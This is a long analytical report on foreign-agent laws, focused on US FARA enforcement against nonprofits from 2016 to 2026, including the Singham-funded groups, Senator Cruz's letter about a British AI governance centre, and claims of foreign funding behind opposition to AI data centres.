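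These studies mainly cover government funding, and private foundations may behave differently. They have no diplomatic relationship to protect, but also no embassy to negotiate an exemption. The health charity's foundation in Vienna would have to decide for itself whether a grant was worth the legal risk.

### Whether the foreign label persuades people

Governments that restrict foreign funding may expect voters to approve. Christensen and Weinstein found that countries where the public was more anti-American were slightly more likely to restrict foreign funding, but they had opinion data for only 34 countries and called the result suggestive at best.

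Kalin ran a survey experiment between January and June 2026 with about 5,200 people in Türkiye, Hungary and Slovakia. Participants read a short news story in which their own government introduced new rules for civil society groups, including disclosure of funding, limits on public activities and penalties. In some versions the rules applied to all groups, and in others only to foreign-funded ones. The government's stated reason was either transparency or national security. Unlike the cross-country studies, the experiment used random assignment, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the wording and not from the kind of people who read it.

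Limiting the rules to foreign-funded groups did not significantly increase support for them in any of the three countries or make them seem less repressive. Citing national security had neither effect. If anything, people who read that version tended to see the rules as more repressive and to support them less.

Failure to find an effect in the experiment does not prove that there is none. If the sample was split evenly, there were roughly 430 people per version in each country, enough to detect a moderate change in opinion but probably not a small one. Reading one article is also very different from seeing and hearing years of billboards and speeches. Hungarians had heard their government attack foreign-funded groups for more than a decade, so many may have thought of those groups even when the story mentioned civil society in general. The period of the experiments also included the Hungarian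 election that removed Orbán, when people may have judged any government proposal by party loyalty.

The 2023 Russian poll, in which most respondents defined foreign agents as traitors, measured opinions of those who carry the label, while Kalin measured opinions of the restrictions. The results seem to conflict, but a label can ruin a group's reputation without making the law behind it popular. The poll was also not an experiment, and its respondents had lived with hostile state television for years, so it cannot show how much the label itself contributed to their views.

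One result from Türkiye did favour the government. People there thought rules covering only foreign-funded groups were less likely to affect ordinary citizens' freedoms than broader rules, but just as repressive. Kalin suggests that singling out foreign-funded groups may work by making people think the repression will affect only others. The result appeared in only one of the three countries, and he warns against generalising from it. If it holds elsewhere, a group that wants public support would do better to explain what its patients or clients could lose than to argue that the law is repressive, which many people may already believe.

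## The United States, 2016–2026: foreign-agent law applied to nonprofits

Congress has hardly changed FARA's wording since 1995, but the Justice Department has enforced it much more since 2016, and members of Congress now regularly accuse advocacy groups of violating it. No advocacy nonprofit appears to have faced a criminal FARA charge in that time. Several have received letters or subpoenas, and a grand jury is investigating the main donor to some of them. Prosecutors also convicted the leaders of one radical group under Section 951, a separate law on agents of foreign governments.

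### Why prosecutors returned to the Act

In September 2016 the Justice Department's Inspector General criticised the department's weak enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Two months later Donald Trump won an election in which Russia had interfered. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated the interference, made FARA one of his main tools. Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, pleaded guilty in 2018 to a conspiracy that included secret lobbying for Ukraine's government. Adam Hickey, then a senior official in the department's National Security Division, later credited Mueller's office with "injecting adrenaline" into enforcement. He also saw some truth in the complaint that a vague law had suddenly become an unpredictable source of criminal liability.

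The law firm Covington (2026) counts several dozen criminal FARA charges since the audit, compared with seven cases in the previous half-century. In 2019 the department won its first civil injunction in nearly 30 years. Press counts tend to be higher because, as the law firm Caplin & Drysdale points out, reporters often describe Section 951 cases as FARA cases.

In 2022 a federal judge limited the department's civil powers by dismissing its suit against a businessman who had tried to persuade the American government to send a Chinese asylum seeker home. According to King & Spalding, the court held that the department could not use a civil suit to make someone register after the work for the foreign principal had ended. A nonprofit can therefore avoid such a suit by ending the relationship, though it could still face criminal charges for what it did earlier.

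### The inquiry into four environmental groups

In June 2018 the Republican-controlled House Natural Resources Committee wrote to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group with an office in Beijing, to ask whether it should register under FARA. The committee suggested that the group needed the goodwill of Chinese officials to work in China, and contrasted the group's praise for China's environmental policies with its lawsuits against the American government.

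By October the committee had also written to the Center for Biological Diversity, the World Resources Institute and Earthjustice. The letter to the Center concerned a lawsuit that it and Japanese campaigners, represented by Earthjustice, had brought to protect the dugong, a sea mammal, from a planned American military base on Okinawa. The World Resources Institute, like the first group the committee wrote to, worked in China.

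The allegations about China described a motive for pleasing a foreign government, but FARA requires a foreign principal's order, request, direction or control. The Okinawa lawsuit fit the law slightly better, since Japanese campaigners may well have asked an American group for help. But a request to join a lawsuit differs from a request to lobby, and FARA exempts lawyers who represent foreign clients in court.

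The inquiry ended when Democrats took over the committee in 2019, according to ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, a list of such investigations since 2018. None of the four groups appears to have registered as a result, and the committee does not seem to have published a finding that any of them should have. In 2023, with Republicans back in control, the committee opened a similar investigation and wrote to the League of Conservation Voters and the anti-war group Code Pink.

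### Letters from both parties

ICNL's list also has about 40 entries for letters from members of Congress, most of them to the Justice Department. The targets include mosques, Chinese student associations, the International Crisis Group and a British AI policy centre.

| Who wrote | Target | Alleged foreign tie |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck Schumer, Democrat | Richard Grenell, acting intelligence director | A Moldovan politician |
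| Robert Menendez, Democrat | David Rivera, former Republican congressman | Venezuela |
| Josh Gottheimer, Democrat, and Don Bacon, Republican | AJ+, an online news channel, and TikTok | Qatar and China |
| Chuck Grassley and other senators, Republicans | Brookings Institution, a think tank | Money from Qatar for its Doha centre |
| Chip Roy, Republican | LIV Golf | Saudi Arabia |
| Liz Cheney, Republican | Environmental groups opposed to fracking | Russia and China |

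Both parties have used the Act against each other's politicians, but almost all the attacks on advocacy groups have come from Republicans. The letters that ICNL attributes to named Democrats concern two politicians and two media companies.

The accusations vary greatly in quality. Menendez's accusation against Rivera was well founded. Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement* reports that in May 2026 a jury convicted Rivera on FARA and money-laundering charges over a secret lobbying campaign for Venezuelan interests. By then Menendez had been convicted in his own foreign bribery case. Cheney's letter argued that the groups' opposition to fracking aligned with the interests of Russia and China, which both sell energy or compete with America for it. But an environmental group would oppose fracking whether or not Russia gained from it. Du Bois's lawyer complained of the same "parallelism"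 in 1951.

A letter from one senator has no legal force, though it can worry donors and prompt the Justice Department to open a file. A committee can issue subpoenas. The department can send a determination letter telling an organisation to register. According to FARA.us, the only known determination letter that led to neither a registration nor a lawsuit is the one the department sent to AJ+ in 2020.

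### A retreat and a reversal in 2025

On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA and Section 951 only for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. The Justice Department would otherwise rely on civil enforcement, regulation and guidance. According to the law firm Venable (2025), many organisations with foreign ties were relieved.

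The relief was only partly justified, because a later attorney general could withdraw Bondi's instructions to prosecutors, and her memo gave defendants no right to have a case dismissed. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, so a group that relied on the memo in 2025 could still face charges over that year's work in 2029.

Cases already under way also continued. In November 2025 a judge sentenced the musician Pras Michel to 14 years in prison for several offences, including secretly lobbying the first Trump administration. According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), his lawyer argued that nobody would bring a FARA case on those facts any more, but the prosecutor disagreed.

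The case most relevant to think tanks ended without a ruling on the Act's scope. In 2024 prosecutors charged Sue Mi Terry, a Korea analyst and former CIA officer, with secretly working for South Korea's government. They alleged that its intelligence officers gave her luxury handbags and about $37,000 for her think tank's Korea programme. She denied the allegations. *Knight Institute's Amicus Brief in support of Defendant* (2025) addressed how far the Act reaches. The department has since deferred the prosecution, which normally means it will drop the charges if the defendant keeps to agreed terms. Analysts who regularly talk to foreign officials still have no court decision on when something said in conversation counts as a request.

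On 25 September 2025 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It also directed investigators to look for FARA violations by nongovernmental organisations, and by Americans living abroad or with "close ties to foreign governments, agents, citizens, foundations, or influence networks". An American version of the health charity, which gets a quarter of its income from a foundation in Vienna, could fit that description.

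The president cannot amend a statute by memorandum, so foreign funding still does not make the charity an agent. But NSPM-7 changes whom investigators look at first, so a funding tie too weak to convict the charity may now attract an investigation, with subpoenas and legal bills. The passage also refers to groups that support or encourage domestic terrorism. That should exclude a vaccination charity, but whether it does depends on how officials interpret "encourage".

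### New readings of an old law

The department can also change how the Act works by reinterpreting its exemptions. On 2 January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, it published a proposal to rewrite the Act's regulations. The main change was to the vague exemption for activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". Officials would weigh all the circumstances, such as how much influence foreign sources had over a domestic nonprofit, "including through financing".

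This would not make foreign funding alone a reason to register, because an organisation needs an exemption only if it is already acting as an agent. But funding would affect whether an agent qualifies for the exemption. For example, the Viennese foundation's programme officer might ask the charity to brief a senator on vaccines. The charity could argue that the briefing mainly serves American patients, but that argument would be weaker if the foundation paid a quarter of its budget.

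The public sent only 16 substantive comments before the March 2025 deadline, by FARA.us's count, and the final rules do not appear to be in force. Meanwhile, the department has been narrowing exemptions through advisory opinions to individual organisations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*. It has posted these opinions online since 2018, so other groups can read how officials interpret the law.

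Members of Congress have also proposed many amendments. A 2024 bill by Senator James Risch would have let the Justice Department demand documents in civil investigations. Officials had complained to the Inspector General that they lacked this power. The bill would also have created civil penalties and raised criminal fines, but it expired with that Congress, according to the list of bills in ICNL's *Foreign Agents Registration Act*. A power to demand documents would help prosecutors find secret instructions, but it would also let them search a nonprofit's correspondence before they had enough evidence to charge it.

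Unlike Russia's parliament, Congress has so far imposed few penalties on agents just for being registered. One exception was a pandemic relief law that barred registered agents from getting forgivable loans.

### The African People's Socialist Party

The African People's Socialist Party, based in St. Petersburg, Florida, campaigns for reparations for slavery. In 2015 its chairman, Omali Yeshitela, travelled to Moscow at the expense of an organisation run by Aleksandr Ionov, a Russian who prosecutors said worked with the FSB security service. In 2016 Ionov also helped pay for a speaking tour to promote a petition accusing the United States of genocide against African people. The FBI raided the party's offices in July 2022, and prosecutors charged its leaders in spring 2023.

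The defendants were charged under Section 951 and the general federal conspiracy law, although *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026), an article in the socialist weekly The Militant, treats this as a FARA case. Prosecutors therefore had to connect the defendants to the Russian government, not just to a private Russian.

In September 2024 a jury acquitted Yeshitela and two white allies from affiliated groups, Penny Hess and Jesse Nevel, of acting as Russian agents. It convicted all three of conspiring to do so, along with Augustus Romain, who led a separate group. Jurors may have believed that the defendants agreed to work for Russia but been unsure that they did, though The Militant calls the verdicts contradictory. The judge gave each of them three years' probation and 300 hours of community service; they could have received five years in prison. A federal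 appeals court upheld the convictions on 5 August 2026.

As in the Peace Information Center case, the activists replied that the views were their own, and Yeshitela had demanded reparations for decades before he met Ionov. But this time Ionov's messages and payments gave prosecutors evidence of a foreign link.

Sincere belief in a cause is evidently not a complete defence for people who agree to promote it for a foreign government. But the verdict is weak evidence of how courts would apply FARA, particularly to a group whose only foreign tie is to a private foundation. Civil-liberties lawyers can still object that a dawn raid and four years of litigation were a heavy response to activities punished with community service.

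### The groups funded by Neville Roy Singham

Neville Roy Singham, an American, sold his software consultancy, Thoughtworks, for $785 million in 2017 and moved to Shanghai. He has since given hundreds of millions of dollars to left-wing organisations around the world. More than $22 million from a fund he controlled went to The People's Forum, an activist centre in New York, between 2017 and 2022, according to a Fox News report cited by Gothamist. His money has also provided up to a quarter of the budget of Code Pink, which his wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded. In 2023 The New York Times reported that he worked closely with Chinese state media and financed propaganda for Beijing.

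Singham appears in eight entries on ICNL's list of letters. In 2024, Senators Lindsey Graham and Marco Rubio asked the Justice Department to investigate 18 nonprofits that had allegedly taken his money, and in June 2025 a House committee wrote to Singham himself.

#### Two ways to make a case

Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) argued in an April letter that The People's Forum and Code Pink had two foreign principals, Singham and the Chinese government. Showing that Singham was a principal requires different evidence from showing that the Chinese government was.

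Singham could be a foreign principal even if the Chinese government was not involved, because FARA's definition includes American citizens whose permanent home is abroad. He lives in Shanghai, but he could argue that he plans to return and that his permanent home is still in the United States. If a court decided that his home was in China, prosecutors would need to show only that a group did political work at his request or direction.

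The Foreign Agents Registration Act is associated with foreign propaganda, but oddly it can also apply to a charity acting at the request of an American living abroad. If an American doctor retires to Lisbon and asks a health charity in the United States to campaign for cheaper insulin, the doctor becomes a foreign principal and the charity may have to register, which it would not have to do if the doctor had retired to Florida.

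To treat China as the principal, prosecutors would need evidence that its officials directed the groups or used Singham as an intermediary. Much of the public evidence is weaker. Members of Congress point to content that matches Chinese government positions and say Code Pink became less critical of China after Singham's money arrived. The timing is suspicious, but Code Pink's co-founder, who is married to Singham, could have changed her mind because of his beliefs, without either of them receiving instructions.

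The Federalist (2026), a conservative outlet that dislikes Singham's politics, concludes that the provable facts show a rich man funding "sincere and long-held political views". This is a good reply to the theory about Beijing, but it does not fully answer the theory about Singham himself, because a donor with sincere beliefs can still give instructions to advance them.

#### The grand jury and the subpoenas

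A federal grand jury in New York began issuing subpoenas in the summer of 2026. Lynch and Jacobs (2026), in *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated*, reported for CBS News that the investigation had started with possible FARA violations and expanded to whether Singham's nonprofits had filed false tax returns. *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (2026), a press report on Republican Senator Jim Banks' website, also lists possible bank fraud, wire fraud and money laundering.

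If prosecutors brought financial charges, they would not have to resolve the difficult question of agency, which is whether anyone in New York campaigned at the request of someone in Shanghai. They would have to prove only that someone lied on a form or hid the source of money. A conviction on those charges could destroy the groups without clarifying what FARA means.

On 21 July the House Ways and Means Committee ordered The People's Forum to hand over information about its donors and its communications with Singham, and threatened it with contempt of Congress if it refused. It also subpoenaed the news outlet BreakThrough News and the research institute Tricontinental. The New York Civil Liberties Union helped organise a statement defending The People's Forum, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund also signed, City & State (2026) reported. The NAACP has particular reason to worry about demands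 for names because Alabama once tried to force it to reveal its members. The Supreme Court stopped the state in 1958 because exposure would have put the members in danger.

The House Ways and Means Committee (2026) replied that it was studying whether the tax rules for nonprofits deal adequately with foreign influence, and that it needed a real example. It said it chose this group because of the evidence, not from an improper motive. Congress needs facts to write laws, and the sums in this case are large enough to justify questions. But a study of Singham's influence does not obviously require the names of the centre's other donors.

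Some of the committees' evidence relies on remote associations. In its letter to Singham, the House Oversight Committee (2025) mentioned that a man who reportedly confessed to killing a couple outside a Jewish museum had been associated with the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a group the committee linked to The People's Forum. The party said the man's association with it was brief and ended in 2017. Even a closer connection would not show that anyone was Singham's agent.

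Prosecutors do not appear to have charged Singham or any of the groups by early December 2026. In *US probes Singham-linked groups; funding in India, Europe protests under scanner* (2026), published in late October, the Indian news agency IANS still described the groups as under congressional scrutiny. It was reporting on claims that the groups had a role in Indian street protests, and noted that no evidence had emerged that they funded or directed the protests.

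#### What enforcement could reveal

Grassley argues that the public has a right to know who is trying to influence its government for foreign interests. He cites FARA disclosures showing that China has spent at least $418 million to influence American politics since 2016. The figure shows that registration can produce useful information, but it covers only disclosed spending, so it cannot show how much remains hidden.

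The better argument for enforcement comes from the cases that ended in convictions. Rivera and Michel were paid to approach American officials while hiding whom they worked for, and voters would have wanted to know. If Chinese officials choose the themes of The People's Forum's campaigns, the people who attend its events have the same interest in knowing. A grand jury can examine bank records and private messages, which journalists cannot, and Singham's critics may turn out to be right.

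Opponents mostly object to the harm an investigation can do before anyone proves wrongdoing. The Peace Information Center closed before its trial, and a modern group can also run out of money while it answers subpoenas. Most targets oppose the administration on immigration, Gaza, Cuba or energy. In July 2026 the FBI said it had identified "nefarious" funding of protests and was working with prosecutors towards indictments over political violence (Nomani and Phillips, 2026, *FBI says new mission center has identified 'nefarious' protest funding and subjects*). The FBI can properly investigate violence, but most protesters commit none, and donors may stop giving before they learn which groups the FBI means.

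### The warning of September 2026

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued a public notice headed "Liability for Unregistered Foreign Agents". The department described FARA and Section 951 as defences against foreign governments that use secret agents and covert money to "illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings". It warned that both citizens and foreigners could face prosecution.

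Its mention of demonstrations attracted attention. The journalist Ken Klippenstein wrote in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (2026) that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in "any public activity", including "public demonstrations", must now notify the government. The People's Forum gave a similar account in *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), a statement reposted by the activist group Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement. The Forum argued that the department was preparing to prosecute people for opposing the war on Iran or the blockade of Cuba, because foreign governments also oppose those policies.

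Neither law goes that far, and the notice could not change them. Both apply only to someone who acts as an agent. If the health charity holds a rally for cheaper insulin, and the Danish government also wants cheaper insulin, the charity does not have to register. It may have to register if a Danish official asks it to hold the rally, but that has been true for decades, because FARA's definition of political activity already covers attempts to influence the public.

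The notice therefore added no new legal duty, though its emphasis and some of its language were new. Under FARA, influencing public debate for a foreigner is illegal only if the person fails to register, and "sedition" is not an element of either law. A protester without a lawyer could easily conclude that the message of a demonstration, and not only who ordered it, might make it a crime. If people stay home for that reason, the notice will have had a chilling effect even if no one is prosecuted.

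Lawyers who advise companies and nonprofits read the notice more calmly. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) calls it a reminder, notes that enforcement had been relatively quiet for a year, and says the notice may signal more cases soon. Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, published a six-step plan for firms with foreign clients in *DOJ FARA Warning* (2026). Hickey, who had left government by then, discussed the notice on a podcast that described it as "unusual" (Aaron and Hickey (2026), in *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*).

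The indictments of the next 11 weeks look much like those Bondi's memo allowed. In November a grand jury charged a Russian, Igor D'iu, under Section 951 over an alleged scheme to spy on a technology and defence company in Silicon Valley (Department of Justice, *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia*, 2026). On 1 December another grand jury charged a Chinese citizen with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and making false statements, after border officers had encountered her at Detroit's airport (Department of Justice, *Chinese 'Businesswoman' Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent*, 2026). The department's summaries of the two cases do not mention any nonprofit or demonstration.

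## Foreign-influence charges against critics of AI, 2024–2026

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department whether a British research group should have registered under FARA before it tried to influence American AI policy. In 2026 other Republicans made similar accusations against Americans who oppose AI data centres.

The two kinds of target have little in common. The British AI safety group studies severe risks from advanced AI. Most opponents of data centres are local residents and environmental organisations worried about electricity bills, water and noise. Some people have both concerns, but proof that a foreigner had paid for a campaign against a data centre in Utah would not show that anyone abroad directs AI safety research.

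### Senator Cruz's letter

Cruz was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and would soon chair it. In his letter of 21 November (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he accused the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, of engaging in political activity without registering. That week the Centre was co-hosting an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute, a British government body that studies and tests advanced AI. It had also answered federal agencies' requests for public comments, spoken at the Senate's AI Insight Forum and sent staff to lobby policymakers in Washington. Cruz added that a draft government guide on the misuse of powerful AI models cited the Centre several times.

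FARA defines political activity broadly enough to cover most of this, though none of it was very secret. The agencies had invited public comments, and the Senate held the forum.

The harder question is whether the Centre acted as anyone's agent. Cruz wrote that an organisation must register if a foreign principal directs, controls or mostly finances its activities and it does political work in that principal's interests. He reached this reading by omitting the words "of a person any of" from the clause on foreign financing in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Agents and Propaganda* chapter. Without those words, the clause seems to describe the agent instead of an intermediary, much like the clause in the act Georgia passed four months later. The Justice Department's regulations, published online in the eCFR, put the clause in their definition of a foreign principal.

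The misquotation added little to Cruz's case, since he did not allege that the Centre had a foreign funder. He based his argument on its location and leadership. The Centre was based mainly in Britain, most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens, and its American branch was, he wrote, a "shell subsidiary" with a "virtual office". He concluded that the Centre was a "principal of a foreign agent", a phrase that leaves unclear who was working for whom.

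The Centre itself may have been the foreign principal. An organisation whose principal place of business is in Britain meets that definition, and FARA counts a foreign principal's employees as its agents if they do political work for it inside the United States. A researcher who flew from London to lobby for the Centre's proposals might therefore have had to register, and so might the American branch. The law firm Wiley reads the letter this way in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024). In at least one similar case, according to a summary by ICNL, the Justice Department told the founders of a planned American nonprofit that the new body would probably be an agent of the foreign nonprofit setting it up.

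That legal argument is respectable, but it makes the case sound much less sinister. The public would learn how much the Centre spent in the United States and on what, which may be worth knowing. The only foreign connection revealed would be that the Centre's staff work for the Centre. Staff who lobbied could also have used the exemption that lets agents of private foreign principals register as ordinary lobbyists.

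The other candidate is the British government, which Cruz seems to mean in the letter's opening paragraph. As evidence, he cited the joint conference and some "research collaborations" with the AI Safety Institute. If British officials had specifically asked the Centre to help run a conference meant to change American policy, that might count as a request under FARA. Cruz did not cite any such request, and he did not claim that British officials had asked for the public comments, the Senate appearance or the lobbying. He also wrongly called the Institute Britain's "AI regulator". On the next page he quoted its actual task, to develop ways of understanding the risks of advanced AI and to make its governance possible.

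### The academic exemption

Cruz had a stronger argument in a footnote about FARA's exemption for academic and scientific work. He said that the exemption protects only people who do nothing else, and that under Justice Department advice of June 2023 any political activity would forfeit it. The Act does use the word "only", but Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022), by lawyers at Covington, explains that the department's regulation withholds the exemption when an agent does political work "for or in the interests of" the foreign principal. Cruz left out this condition. The planned American nonprofit in ICNL's summary could claim the exemption as long as it did no political work on a foreign principal's behalf.

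Some lawyers think even the regulation goes too far. A commentary co-written by Ovtchinnikova points out that the statute does not contain the ban on political work. It argues that the exemption makes more sense if it is meant for political work that advances genuine scholarship, since people who do nothing registrable do not need an exemption. This argument is good but not conclusive. Even on the department's reading, the exemption would protect some academics, because FARA also covers nonpolitical roles, such as publishing information for a foreign principal.

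The Justice Department does grant the exemption. In July 2023 it accepted one applicant's claim after reading two explanatory emails and some sample materials (Justice Department 2023). A study of AI regulation would have a good chance of qualifying, but lobbying officials to adopt its recommendations is much harder to call purely academic. If the Centre's staff were agents at all, the exemption probably would not have covered everything they did.

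A spokesperson for the Centre called it "a strictly independent organisation" and said it would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. Cruz had asked the Justice Department for any registration documents and its correspondence with the Centre by 12 December 2024. The department did not immediately respond to FedScoop's reporter. It does not appear to have answered Cruz publicly, and there is no sign that it told the Centre to register. Cruz's party has controlled the department since January 2025, so the lack of action is hard to blame on the Biden administration.

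### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

By spring 2026 data centres had become unpopular in the United States. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building them in their own communities. In March Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored a House counterpart.

Much of the case that foreigners were behind opposition to AI comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). In it, Sam Lyman alleges that influence reaches Americans through foreign state media, groups funded by the Shanghai-based American Neville Roy Singham, and grants from European billionaires. He accepts that Americans have legitimate concerns about water, energy costs and the grid, but thinks they should know who pays for the campaigns.

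The evidence on state media is easy to check. In October 2025 the Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for rising energy prices in parts of the United States, and two Chinese newspapers ran similar pieces in spring 2026. Russia's RT promoted campaigns to ban data centres in four states. Lyman writes that an "asymmetry" exposes the operation, because China subsidises up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres.

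That makes Chinese state media hypocritical, but it does not connect them to anyone in Utah or Maine. They published these pieces under their own names. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* notes that American and other international outlets have run many stories on the same subjects. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, thinks Chinese state media care much more about promoting China's own data centres, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report.

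Lyman has better evidence that Singham's groups form a network than that they take foreign direction. Tricontinental, a research institute that Singham funds, has criticised American restrictions on chip exports since 2021, and one of its newsletters opened by quoting a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson. The anti-war group Code Pink, which Singham has also funded, attacked planned data centres in Louisiana and Wyoming in January 2026. On 27 March, Tricontinental and a sister outlet, Peoples Dispatch, each published an article, one on China's efforts to overcome American technology restrictions and the other on AI in the war on Iran. Lyman calls publication on the same day "often the signature of a coordinated messaging operation". Two outlets with the same funder might well coordinate their publishing, but that would be little evidence that Beijing chose the topics.

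One accusation became stronger as people repeated it. In 2024 the Delhi police, in charges against NewsClick, an Indian news site in Singham's network, alleged that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster". Lyman attributes this to the police in the body of his report, but in his conclusion he writes that the Indian payments were "judicially identified" as Chinese government money, which treats a police allegation as a judge's finding. When Senator Tom Cotton cited the report in June, he claimed that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the whole network's paymaster.

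### Two billion dollars and 39 million

The largest figure Lyman cites is the more than $2 billion that six charitable funds with foreign ties gave to American advocacy groups. The figure comes from Americans for Public Trust, a group that campaigns against such funding, and covers many years and causes. The Oak Foundation in Geneva gave more than $750 million of this to over 150 American groups in the decade to 2024.

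A much smaller figure concerns data centres. The American Energy Institute, which opposes restrictions on energy development, reported that 12 organisations campaigning against data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, about 2% of the larger sum. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Foreign Dark Money Claims Collide With Anger Over Wyoming Data Centers* (2026), the institute compiled the figure from tax filings, annual reports and grant databases. The news outlet says it did not verify the institute's conclusions.

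| Sum | Donor | Recipient | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $2 billion | Six funds with foreign ties | American advocacy groups in general | Many causes over many years |
| About $278 million | Singham | Six American nonprofits | Grants from 2017 to 2023 |
| More than $39 million | Mainly Swiss, British and Danish donors | 12 groups opposed to data centres | Foreign gifts to those groups, not just for data-centre work |
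| $1.255 million | Wyss Foundation | Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund | One grant listed for 2024 |

Even the $39 million does not measure spending against data centres, because it counts entire grants whatever their purpose. Suppose a health charity has a grant for vaccinations from a foundation in Vienna, and signs a petition against a data centre because it is worried about fumes from the backup generators. If the American Energy Institute added the charity to its list, the entire grant would count as foreign money behind the opposition to data centres. A report by Power the Future, a group that campaigns against environmentalists, has a similar problem. It counted more than $13 million in gifts to three large progressive organisations, but Fox News noted that it was unclear whether the donors had meant the money for opposing data centres.

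The list of recipients suggests that foreign donors may have strengthened groups that would have opposed data centres anyway. Blackmon's *More Foreign Funding For Data Center Oppo Revealed* reports that the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss gave almost $14 million to the Indivisible Project, Americans for Financial Reform, the Sierra Club and Greenpeace USA. The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* adds several environmental groups, including 350.org, which received $7.5 million from Oak. Most of these organisations were fighting fossil fuels or large companies long before AI needed so much electricity. Jason Isaac, who heads the American Energy Institute, similarly told Columbia Gorge News that groups with a long record of opposing American energy development were now targeting AI infrastructure. Strengthening such groups would be real influence,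 and people may reasonably want to know about it, but it would not require anyone abroad to have given instructions.

FARA also applies differently to these donors. Oak, a Swiss foundation, is clearly a foreign principal, but prosecutors would still have to show that a grantee acted at Oak's request or under its direction. The Wyss Foundation is an American charity, and an individual is a foreign principal only while outside the United States, so a Swiss citizen who lives in Wyoming can ask an American group to campaign without making it a foreign agent.

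The recipients that the Bitcoin Policy Institute names are environmental, anti-war, left-wing and financial-reform organisations, and none is an AI safety group. Lyman mentions the AI Now Institute, which published a guide to stopping data centres through state and local policy, but describes the people who wrote such guides as the "domestic" part of the campaign. AI Now mostly studies the power of technology companies and the social effects of AI, rather than the danger of losing control of advanced systems.

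The report covers AI safety through a panel that Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026 on "the existential threat of AI". Two of the four speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, were Chinese. Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue is a Tsinghua University professor who advises China's State Council. Lyman calls the event the culmination of an influence campaign, mainly because both men had often appeared in Chinese state media and because Sanders had proposed his halt on data centres a month earlier.

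An official adviser to the Chinese government has interests that his audience should know about. But FARA requires a request from the foreign principal, and here the request came from Sanders, who invited the two men. Scientists who worry about catastrophic AI also have reason to talk to colleagues in China, since American and Chinese companies build the most advanced systems. If speaking alongside a Chinese official were evidence of Chinese direction, almost any attempt to negotiate on AI risks would look suspicious. Lyman himself accepts that the two countries may one day have to negotiate on AI safety.

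### Timing and shared opinions

In December 2025 more than 230 organisations signed a letter from the environmental group Food & Water Watch asking Congress to halt new data centres. Sanders introduced his bill 107 days later. Lyman writes that such "efficiency" is usually a sign of coordinated advocacy rather than spontaneous grassroots opposition, and notes that some signatories had foreign donors.

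The groups coordinated, since they signed the same letter, but the bill's timing does not suggest foreign influence. A senator who already agreed with them could easily produce a bill in three and a half months, and Lyman does not compare this with how long other bills took after letters from groups with only American donors. The Free Beacon's article and its repost name 11 signatories with foreign money, fewer than one in 20. Others may have unidentified foreign donors, but on these figures the letter would have looked much the same without the foreign-funded signatories.

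The argument from shared opinions has a similar weakness, because people can support a policy that helps China for reasons unrelated to China. Slowing American data centres might well help China, as the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman warned when they criticised Sanders's bill. But a family in Virginia could support the bill because their electricity bill has doubled, without caring what the Chinese government thinks. In the Du Bois case, prosecutors tried to use shared opinions to show that the defendants were foreign agents, and the judge would not let the jury speculate on that basis.

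Lyman concedes part of this at the end of the report, where he leaves investigators to determine whether the three channels "formally coordinate". Earlier he had called them an "extensive, multiyear foreign influence campaign". *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that neither Lyman's study nor Power the Future's establishes direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign.

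On 29 June the institute published a second report, which concentrates on the Party for Socialism and Liberation, an American party that it calls the political arm of Singham's network. Psyop Anatomy, a website that maps the institute's findings, lists 21 of the party's campaigns in 14 states. The campaigns supposedly delayed, shrank or blocked about $23.6 billion of investment, and their outcomes supposedly included ten temporary local bans on construction. But the first report had counted at least 54 such bans by May. On the institute's own numbers, most places that stopped construction did so without a known campaign by the party. Where the party did campaign, residents may already have been winning when it joined them.

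The institute has its own interest in the outcome. According to Domino Theory, it promotes policies that "support Bitcoin's growth", and Bitcoin, like AI, depends on large amounts of computing power. Lyman used to direct public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital-assets and AI infrastructure company, and later wrote speeches for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Much of his evidence comes from public records, so these ties matter more for his conclusions than for his figures.

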